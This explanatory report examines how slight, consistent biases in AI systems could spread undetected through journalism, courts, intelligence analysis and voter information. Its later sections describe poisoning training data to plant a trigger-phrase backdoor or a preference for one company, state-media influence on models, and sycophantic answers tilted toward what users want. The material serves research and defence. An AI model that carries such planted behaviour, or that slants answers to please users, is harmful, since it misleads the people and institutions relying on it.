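# Slightly biased AI systems in journalism, courts, intelligence analysis and voting information

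## What the concern is and how institutions normally catch errors

Journalists, judges, intelligence analysts and voters now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find information, check sources and review evidence. Most of these systems are built on a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Language models are also behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A system has a subtle bias if its outputs lean consistently in one direction, but too slightly to notice in any single answer. The bias may be accidental or deliberate. In either case, it could slightly influence many articles, rulings, assessments and votes, and the people relying on the system might never find out.

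When lawyers ask AI tools for cases that support a claim, the tools have often invented them. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed fictitious authorities from ChatGPT, and a murder case in Australia in which a senior barrister had to apologize to the court for the same thing. Anyone can look up an invented case and find that it does not exist. But if the tool returns only real, correctly described cases and leaves out the one that contradicts the claim, a judge who looks up every citation will find no false entry.

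Invented cases leave a public record. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI fabrications, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. This is harder to catch than an invented case because a checker has to read the authority, not just confirm that it exists. The omission of a relevant case gets onto such a list only if someone else finds the case.

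In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) measured both false reports and omissions in commercial products. They put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law to AI survey tools from two legal publishers, and compared the answers with a table that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand. Westlaw AI reported 596 provisions that the table did not contain. Lexis+ AI reported only 97 such provisions, but it found just 29% of those the table did contain. Users can check a reported provision by opening the cited statute, but when the answer leaves out a state, they have no citation to check.

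### Random error, bias and undetected failure

Random errors have no consistent direction, whereas bias is a consistent departure from the reference answer, which is whatever the tester has declared correct. The output on case *i* is *r*ᵢ + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *r*ᵢ is the reference answer, *b* is the bias and *e*ᵢ is a random error that averages zero. Averaging over *n* independent cases shrinks the random error roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged.

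Suppose an AI system rates the strength of evidence on a 100-point scale. Its ratings have random errors with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points, and a bias of 1 point toward the prosecution. No reader could detect the bias in any one case, because it is only a tenth of the size of the typical random error. Averaged over 10,000 cases, the random error shrinks to about 0.1 point, but the bias is still 1 point.

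A side test by Afane and colleagues shows the two patterns in real products. They asked 24 of their questions in two ways, first for all states at once and then for three states at a time. Lexis+ AI changed its answer on 12 of the 24, eight times from no to yes and four times from yes to no. Westlaw AI answered yes to all 24 both times, and seven of those answers were wrong. A tester who looked only for consistency would have preferred Westlaw AI, even though all its errors were in the same direction. This bias is easy to see in a short table, but a user who asked one question would have seen only a confident yes.

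An undetected failure is a wrong or slanted output that passes every check and leaves no sign that anything went wrong. Whether an error counts therefore depends partly on the checking. An invented case that nobody looks up is an undetected failure, but any later reader can expose it in a minute. Omissions last longer, partly because language models tend to answer as if nothing were missing. Demir used a set of 5,314 legal passages in which a model must pick the holding (the legal rule that a court's decision stands for) of a cited case. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as an option. Six language models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. They were mostly cheap models running with little reasoning, so the strongest current systems may do better, but the test shows that a model's answer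 can give no sign that the correct material was missing.

Any claim of bias depends on the reference used to measure it, and that reference can be wrong. Afane and colleagues also tested a research tool called STARA, which seemed to report 181 provisions that did not exist. When they read the statutes, they found that 135 of these were real and that the government's lawyers had missed them. Correcting the reference table raised STARA's measured accuracy from 83% to 92%.

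A summary of a statute can at least be checked against the statute's text, but on political questions people disagree about what to check a summary against. A summary of the minimum wage debate could give each side equal space, weight the arguments by what economists have found, or reflect what the public believes, and if it meets one of these standards it will usually fail the other two. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in the summary and still disagree about whether it is neutral. The political center also differs between countries.

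Testers can partly get around this with a paired test, which gives a system two inputs that differ in one irrelevant detail and compares the outputs. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* describes one for legal advice, in which two users ask for an assessment of the same letter on the same facts, but one hints that she hopes the letter is wrong. The tester then compares the conclusions, the authorities cited and the treatment of adverse law. The tester doesn't need to know the right assessment, because the two answers are compared with each other, but a system that slants both equally will pass.

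### How four institutions check claims

In a newsroom, a reporter confirms a claim with documents or a second source, and an editor asks how the reporter knows. Legally risky stories also go to a lawyer. If a published story is wrong, the people in it complain and the outlet prints a correction. Omissions are mostly exposed by rival outlets, because an editor can question only what is in the draft, while a rival that spoke to different people may publish the missing part the next day. This check works as long as the two outlets did their research separately.

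Courts rely on opposing sides to catch errors, since each has a motive to find what the other left out. The judge and the judge's clerks also read the authorities, and a higher court can review the result. American ethics rules also require a lawyer to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the opponent has missed. But this duty covers only authority the lawyer knows about, so it doesn't apply when a research tool omits a case and the lawyer never learns of it.

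Opposing counsel can miss even invented cases. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) discusses *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal in which opposing counsel did not alert the court to fabricated citations and seems to have learned of them only from the court's order. It also warns that software that only confirms a case exists will miss real cases that do not support the claim. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries harder to detect than plain citation errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five AI models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors, but all five models struggled with the subtle categories. Judges, who are supposed to catch what these checks miss, have begun to use AI themselves.

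An intelligence agency grades its sources before it weighs what they report. A common scheme among NATO countries gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The two grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a false story. Analysts state how confident they are in their judgments, and colleagues, often in other agencies, review the draft. Agreement between reports strengthens a judgment only if the reports come from separate sources. Before the 2003 Iraq war, American assessments that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims reached analysts in a long series of reports. The CIA is among the agencies that now use AI in their analysis.

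Election offices mainly publish official information, such as deadlines, polling places and sample ballots, which serves as the authoritative reference. Parties, candidates and local reporters read it and complain when it is wrong. When a voter asks a chatbot, no party official or reporter sees the conversation, so they can't catch errors in it. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 AI answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Thania Sanchez, its head of research, told CyberScoop that chatbots would name the Republican and Democratic candidates but leave out third-party candidates, so a voter would think only two people were running.

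All four institutions assume that their checkers err independently. Suppose two reviewers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both. If they both miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through and the second review adds nothing. Shared errors are more likely when an editor and a rival outlet, or the lawyers on both sides of a case, start from the same AI system. Using AI systems from different companies may not help much. In the example Demir prints, six models from five companies all chose the same wrong holding.

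### How an AI system produces an answer

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, using patterns it learned in training to choose a likely continuation of everything before it. Retrieval adds a search step. The software turns the user's question into one or more queries, runs them on the web or a private collection, ranks the results, and copies the top passages into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes its answer from the combined text, usually with links to some of the passages.

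A relevant document can drop out at any of these steps. The collection may lack it, the search may fail to match its wording, the ranking may put it too low, or the model may leave it out when writing the answer. The user sees the answer and the links but can't see which documents are missing.

The model's input also contains a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company running the product (the operator) places before the user's question. Users usually cannot see it. It can set the tone, list sources to prefer or rule out topics. It applies to every conversation on the product, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

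Readers may miss an AI system's error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Psychologists who studied flight crews in the 1990s distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A lawyer makes an error of commission by citing an AI tool's invented case in a filing, and an error of omission by not searching for contrary authority because the tool listed none. Automation bias can weaken institutional checks because an editor or a reviewing analyst can be as prone to it as the person who wrote the draft.

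### Accident, a provider's choice and outside manipulation

A bias can reach an answer by accident. STARA missed 69 provisions in the unemployment insurance test, and 24 of those misses came from just two of the 40 question types. To save computing costs, the researchers had filtered the statutes by keyword, and the filter excluded provisions from states that worded those two rules unusually. The misses were therefore not random, though nobody intended them. Outdated information can also cause accidental bias in answers about voting. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from a research group that studies online manipulation, points out that voting rules differ by state and often by county, and change between elections. A model that learned last cycle's rules will err consistently toward them.

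A provider can also choose what its system favors or leaves out, through training, the system prompt or product design. Some of these choices are public and easy to defend. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google switches off AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for certain breaking-news queries and shows links to original reporting instead. Other choices can be hard to distinguish from accidents. Afane and colleagues judged that Lexis+ AI favored speed over completeness. If so, its maker chose speed but presumably didn't intend to hide any particular state's law, so the omissions count as accidents.

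Outsiders can manipulate an AI system they neither own nor run. They can poison its training data, which means planting material there to change how the model behaves. They can also exploit data voids, which are subjects on which few reliable pages exist. Poor or planted pages then dominate the search results that a chatbot retrieves and uses in its answer. ISD's earlier research found that hostile actors can influence chatbots by exploiting data voids.

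The same output can have different causes, and the cause determines who is responsible and what would fix the problem. A chatbot that leaves out a minor-party candidate may have retrieved an old page, followed an operator's instruction to be brief, or drawn on pages that a rival campaign planted. An audit, which is a planned test of a deployed system from outside, can establish that the candidate is missing. Finding out why requires the system prompt, the search logs or the training records, which usually only the provider holds.

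### How many people use these systems

Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), found that 49% of American adults use AI chatbots and 24% use them daily. The most common use is searching for information, at 42% of all adults. Far more people see AI summaries in search engine results, often without having asked for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% saw them at least sometimes in August 2026, and that the share who saw them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59% in a year.

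News and voting are smaller uses. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of Americans get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. Worldwide, the Reuters Institute found that 10% use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information in October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Of this group, 71% used chatbots to check claims they had heard, and 40% wanted details of registration, polling places or voting by mail, according to a local news summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Eight percent of adults is still about 20 million people, far more than the number of votes that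 decide a close election.

Many users know that chatbots make mistakes. In Haner's survey, 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots said they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure reflects only errors people recognize, so a slight bias would hardly show up in it. Some users also rely on the chatbot to check sources. The Reuters Institute found that a third of those who use one for news ask it to judge how reliable a source is. Following the links would be a more independent check, but *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found from browsing data that people who saw an AI summary clicked through to other websites less often than people who did not. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 20% of American adults said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate.

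## Theory: how a small bias spreads and why nobody notices

A person who checks every answer can still miss a slight bias, because it changes very little in one person's work. Suppose a reviewer decides 50 cases a year, each equally likely to go either way. An AI system summarizes the evidence with a slight lean, which raises the chance of one outcome from 50% to 53%. On average, this adds 1.5 decisions a year to the 25 expected without the bias. Chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about 3.5 (the standard deviation, √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5)), so neither the reviewer nor a supervisor would see anything odd in a year with 27 such decisions.

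If 2,000 reviewers use the same system, they decide 100,000 close cases a year, and the shift changes 3,000 of them. Chance would typically move the number decided each way by only about 160, so anyone who pooled the decisions and knew that half should have gone each way could see the bias. But each reviewer sees only 50 cases, and nobody knows the correct split for real cases. A 3-point shift changes almost nothing where the evidence is overwhelming, so the total effect depends on how many decisions are close.

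### When a second checker misses the same errors

Two checkers can share some of their misses without sharing all of them. The correlation ρ (rho) measures the overlap, from 0 if their misses are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If each checker misses a share *p* of the errors, the share that gets past both is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose again that two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses were unrelated, 1% of errors would get past both. When ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 4.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 5.5%. Testing each reviewer alone would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 10%.

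*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the share of errors that gets past two checkers as *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares each checker misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. This share can't exceed what the better checker misses on its own. If one misses 10% and the other 5%, then 0.5% gets past both when their misses are unrelated, and up to 5% when they overlap completely. A checker whose misses are more independent is therefore an improvement only if it isn't also much less accurate.

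When two checkers share an error, they agree, just as they do when both are right. Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to catch some of these shared errors without an answer key. They asked pairs of models about opposite statements, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were wrong but consistent. A subtle bias would probably cause many errors of this kind, since a system that always leans the same way can be wrong without contradicting itself.

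### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. When a model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

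This agreement rate measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. The ρ in the formula above depends instead on how often they get the same questions wrong. Two models with independent errors would have a ρ of 0, but their agreement rate would still be 100% if they picked the same wrong option whenever both erred. The rate can also be high simply because one wrong option is so close to the right answer that every model tends to pick it.

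If two models fail on the same question but give different answers, a person comparing the answers can at least see that something is wrong. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

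Two studies measured ρ itself. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average of 0.46 among 15 models on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set. On the mixed set, ρ was only slightly lower for models from different companies (0.46) than for models from the same company (0.53). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average of 0.39. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, a ρ between 0.38 and 0.46 means that 4.4% to 5.1% of errors get past both, instead of 1%.

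Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli calculated that the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The formula is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) for *k* judges with correlation ρ, so at this correlation even an unlimited number would match only about 2.6 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible readings.

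Average correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen gave 67 models 330 math problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. Gorbett and colleagues tried mixing model families to reduce shared failures, and took each model's verdict from readings of its internal activity. With one reading method, both models in a mixed pair accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

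A shared bias also requires that the errors go in the same direction. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also reports that their errors correlated at 0.77, but part of that correlation comes from how error is calculated. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who said 50% almost every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The overestimates are better evidence of a shared bias.

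*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers varied independently around its average, so averaging them would cancel the variation. But different models' averages were wrong in the same direction on the same questions. If the models' biases had been unrelated, averaging 15 models would have cut the bias to about a quarter. In two of the comparisons, it hardly shrank. These were small models, but Kim and colleagues found that errors become more alike as models improve, so larger ones may not do better.

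### One model behind several reports

Shared errors also mislead people who combine evidence from several reports. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Someone who started at even odds should now put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if two analysts took their conclusions from the same model, which had read the same documents, the second report adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A reader who assumes the reports are independent will think the chance of being wrong is 6% when it is 20%.

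Agreement between two different models is stronger evidence than one report but weaker than two independent reports. If each model is right 80% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.39, the average among Kohli's judges, their agreement favors the claim by (0.64 + 0.39 × 0.16) to (0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16), or about 7 to 1. One report would favor it by 4 to 1, and two independent reports by 16 to 1.

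People made this mistake long before AI, as in the Curveball case. AI can make a common origin harder to spot, because a model's wording varies from answer to answer and analysts may not say they used one.

### When many institutions share one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both, then hires the highest-ranked candidate left. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the runner-up from the same list. With its own list, that firm would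 often have had a different first choice. When two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either one is on average better than the runner-up.

Sharing a list therefore puts the firms at a disadvantage, and the algorithm must be somewhat more accurate than the human evaluators to make up for it. At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm will do equally well with either method. But it would do better if the rival went back to a human evaluator, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. So at this level, both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm gains by adopting it whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had. The loss comes from giving up an independent opinion, so the proof holds even if the algorithm is unbiased.

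The result doesn't apply directly to evidence, because two firms can't hire the same person but two newspapers can quote the same document. Choosing what to investigate is a closer parallel. If two newsrooms with few reporters rank their leads with the same tool, the one that chooses second will take the next lead on the same list, and neither will follow a good lead that the tool ranks low.

The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that competition limits the damage, because a firm that finds good candidates the shared algorithm overlooks gains an advantage. (Raghavan also co-authored the original theorem.) This safeguard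 depends on firms eventually learning whether the people they hired are any good. A judge may never learn that a research tool left out a case.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often such decisions fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. The same ratio can describe missing evidence. For example, if three legal research tools each missed 10% of the relevant rulings independently, only 0.1% of the rulings would be missed by all three. If 2% were actually missed by all three, the ratio would be 20.

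The researchers expected systems with shared components to fail the same people more often. In tests on three datasets, sharing training data reliably raised the ratio, as expected. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how the developers adapted it. Two news or legal products that run on the same company's model may therefore differ in some of their biases. But the models in these experiments were much smaller than current ones, so the finding may not hold for today's products.

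### How AI text comes back as evidence

A bias can also build on itself, because text from one AI system can later reach another as a source:

1. A model answers a question with a slight lean.
2. Someone publishes the answer in an article, a report or a website, often without mentioning the model.
3. A search engine indexes the page, and another AI system retrieves it for a related question.
4. The new answer cites the page, and readers take the citation as independent confirmation.
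5. Some of those readers publish what they learned, so the next search finds more pages with the same lean.

AI-written voter guides that chatbots then cite are one case of this loop.

How far the bias grows depends on how much of the retrieved material came from AI. Suppose a model adds 1 point of bias to the average lean of its sources. A share *s* of those sources repeat earlier AI answers, and the rest are neutral. After many rounds, the bias settles at 1/(1 − *s*) points. If a fifth of the sources repeat AI answers, the bias settles at 1.25 points, only slightly more than the model adds by itself. If half do, it settles at 2 points, and if nine-tenths do, at 10. If all of them do, the bias grows by a point each round without limit. Random errors build up much less, because errors from different rounds partly cancel. With nine-tenths of the sources repeating AI answers, random errors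 would grow to only about 2.3 times their original size.

The loop can also run through people's behavior. In a podcast interview (Hendrix, 2024, *AI and Epistemic Risk*), the media scholar John Wihbey imagined an AI system that writes the local news for a town without a newspaper. Its choice of stories brings residents to a school board meeting, either pleased or angry, and the system then reports on their reaction. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with that report, because the residents did react that way. Wihbey granted that human reporting has never been perfect and that AI could help reporters find relevant past coverage.

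Several things would weaken the loop. Original reporting and official records reduce the share of sources that repeat AI answers. If publishers labeled AI text, search systems could exclude it or give it less weight. Search systems could also trace pages to a common origin and count them as one source. A careful reader can do the same by following citations back to a document or a witness. Plain errors often get corrected because someone runs into the consequences, such as a voter who goes to the wrong polling place and complains. Slanted emphasis has no such consequence, so it can circulate for longer.

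### Does a shared bias threaten public knowledge?

Some researchers think these mechanisms could together damage democracy. Wihbey's *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (2024) argues that AI systems may increasingly determine what people believe and what they think deserves attention, with examples from journalism, content moderation and polling. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, makes a related argument about public debate and government. The case depends on four premises, each open to a serious objection.

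One premise is that many people will rely on a few similar models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that training models to be helpful and uncontroversial narrows the range of ideas they express, so public debate could converge on the same descriptions of a problem and the same arguments. But competing models may lean different ways, which is the strongest objection to this premise. Their draft cites research showing that models reflect their creators' ideologies. The correlations above come mostly from questions with an agreed answer, and models may differ more on political ones.

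Opposite leans could cancel out across a country, but not within a court or agency that buys only one product. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend that public bodies use several providers and compare the models' answers. This would reveal biases that differ between the models, but not those they share. Competition might also push companies to build models that produce more varied ideas. According to the draft, this will happen in scientific research, but the pressure will be weaker in government and legal work, where buyers prefer consistent, cautious language.

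The argument also assumes that a model's lean will change what people think or decide. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues don't expect AI to convert whole populations to one ideology. They rely on older media research, which found that news outlets have only modest power to persuade people directly but more influence over which issues people notice and how they understand them.

Human institutions are already biased, however, so an AI system might only replace one bias with another. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people's errors are correlated too. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' errors across topics already resembled the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. That comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea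 that models learn many of their biases from people.

It is fair to object that an AI system should be compared with the human work it replaces. But even if the average bias stayed the same, judgments could vary less around it. Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, while human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 on the same tests.

Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the forecasts moved toward what the models would have predicted, but no more than expected if the forecasters were just learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it ended soon after ChatGPT's release. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

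Another premise is that AI could lock in today's views. Wihbey notes that models learn from the human past, while democratic life often depends on knowledge people have never written down and preferences they have not yet expressed. One reply is that systems with retrieval can read today's news. Another is that a shared system need not rely on a single method. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged many independent evaluations did better than firms that each used their own. But averaging helped because the evaluations were independent, and combining current language models would help much less.

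Hedden and Raghavan reject several common objections to monoculture but take the risk of too little exploration seriously. They simulated 1,000 people repeatedly choosing between two options with unknown success rates, each time picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start and everyone sees the same record, people may stop trying it, so its record never recovers. When separate groups kept separate records, the simulated society identified the better option more often. Something similar could happen to a reliable but little-known news source. If one widely used system ranks it low early on, few people will read it, and the system will get little evidence that the ranking was wrong.

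The last premise is that nobody can contest the bias. When a newspaper slants a story, its rivals can read it and object in public, but as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note, conversations with a chatbot are private. The best objection is that one consistent bias is easier to correct than thousands of scattered human ones. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about hiring, where an auditor can examine a single algorithm's ranking but would find it hard to untangle the combined effect of many firms' methods. A provider could also correct a bias in every later answer by changing one model or system prompt, which is faster than any court system could retrain all its judges.

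In the illustration with 100,000 cases, no reviewer could see the bias, but it was obvious in the pooled total. Correcting it requires someone who has the record of all the answers, knows what a neutral result would look like and wants the bias removed. Usually only the provider has that record, and a provider that introduced the bias on purpose has no reason to report it. A rival political campaign would have a strong motive to expose the bias, but it can see only the answers to its own questions.

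## Ways a bias gets into a model's answers

A bias can enter an AI system's answers at four points, each controlled by different people. The first is the initial training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The second is the further training that turns the model into an assistant. The third and fourth are the system prompt and retrieval.

### Planted documents in training data

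Developers collect far more text than anyone could read, so an outsider can try data poisoning by publishing material where a crawler (a program that copies web pages) may pick it up. Earlier researchers assumed the attacker would have to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of an attack depends more on the number of planted documents than on their percentage of the training text. The researchers, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They planted documents designed to make the models produce gibberish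 after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to respond to the phrase with gibberish and otherwise wrote normally, even though the documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

This result doesn't show that 250 documents could give a model a political lean. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so almost nothing there counteracts the planted documents. Documents meant to create a lean on a contested subject would have to outweigh everything else in the training data about that subject, and the lean would have to show up in answers to ordinary questions. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the model would still produce gibberish after the later training that turns it into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different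 planted behavior.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to a subtle bias. They planted short texts that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement praising the favored company than to the same statement with the names swapped. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, this rose from 52.5% to 63.7% of the time when the planted texts made up 0.001% of the training text, which is roughly as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment.

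Most of the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to be an assistant on text with nothing planted in it. The poisoned model then favored the company 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the 2.3-point gap could be chance. If it is real, it is about as large as the 3-point shift that no reviewer could see in the illustration with 100,000 cases. Smaller models kept more of the planted preference, so later training may protect large models better, but nobody has run this test on a model as large as the ones people use.

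Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text could reach training data through public comment sections. They combined the share of pages that carry comments, the chance that a comment survives when software extracts the page's text, and the chance that the page passes the developers' quality filters. The result was about 0.13% of pages in a large web crawl, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one open training set. Their simulation used published filters, and companies' private filters may catch more. Developers could also strip out comments before training.

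### State media in training data

A government that controls its country's media can bias a model's answers without deliberately planting material, because its outlets publish many articles, usually free to read, and crawlers collect them along with everything else. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this process for China in *State media control influences large language models*. They gathered about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted, and searched for matching passages in the Chinese-language part of an open training set.

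About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked those sites would remove only a small part of this material.

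Researchers gave Llama 2, an open model, additional training on different sets of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on other news from state-controlled outlets or on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but by less.

Nobody outside the companies can rerun the training of a commercial model, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in its answers. They used a paired test in which the irrelevant detail was the language of the question. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine research assistants compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to China's government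 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%.

Among 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, those with less press freedom also tended to get more favorable answers about their government in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and text in a country's language might favor its government for other reasons. The Llama experiment makes state media a more likely explanation, but it can't show how much of the gap in commercial models comes from state media.

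The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, and Waight and colleagues have since repeated them with current ones. Every newer model they tested still gave answers more favorable to China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. Most users would not notice this difference, because they ask in only one language.

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media supplied only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages in each English-language web crawl. Among these pages, the share from outlets under government control, as opposed to independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Part of this rise reflects a new label for the US agency that runs Voice of America, but with older labels the share still rose from 33% to 82%. The share jumped after mid-2024 mainly because independent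 outlets began blocking crawlers while most controlled outlets did not.

In languages with little text online, state media can be a large part of a model's training data. In one training set, they supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. More than half of the state media pages in each language come from controlled outlets.

Some developers filter state propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, explains that the model's developers remove Russian state propaganda because Russian law suppresses opposing views, so Russian-language text on sensitive topics tends to reflect only the official position. Such a filter can correct one bias, but it is also a provider's decision about what the model should learn, which users can't see in the answers.

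### Later training and differences between makers

Developers next train the model on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. The people who write the examples and set the rating rules can introduce a bias. Ratings can also encourage sycophancy, a tendency to shift an answer toward what the user seems to want. Companies do this training differently, so models that learned from similar web text can end up with different political leanings.

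Waight's team compared nine current models on questions about China, using an AI model as the judge. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was the most favorable to China in both English and Chinese. State media in the Chinese-language training data is therefore a weaker explanation than it would be if the lean appeared mainly in Chinese. DeepSeek's later training and Chinese regulation are plausible causes, but the answers alone can't establish which is responsible. Someone who asks models from two countries the same question might notice that the answers differ, but would not notice a lean that both models share.

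A company that adjusts its model to correct one bias may also introduce another. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after users publicized historically inaccurate pictures that resulted from such an adjustment. Those errors were easy to see, but users would probably not have noticed a similar change in the emphasis of a written summary.

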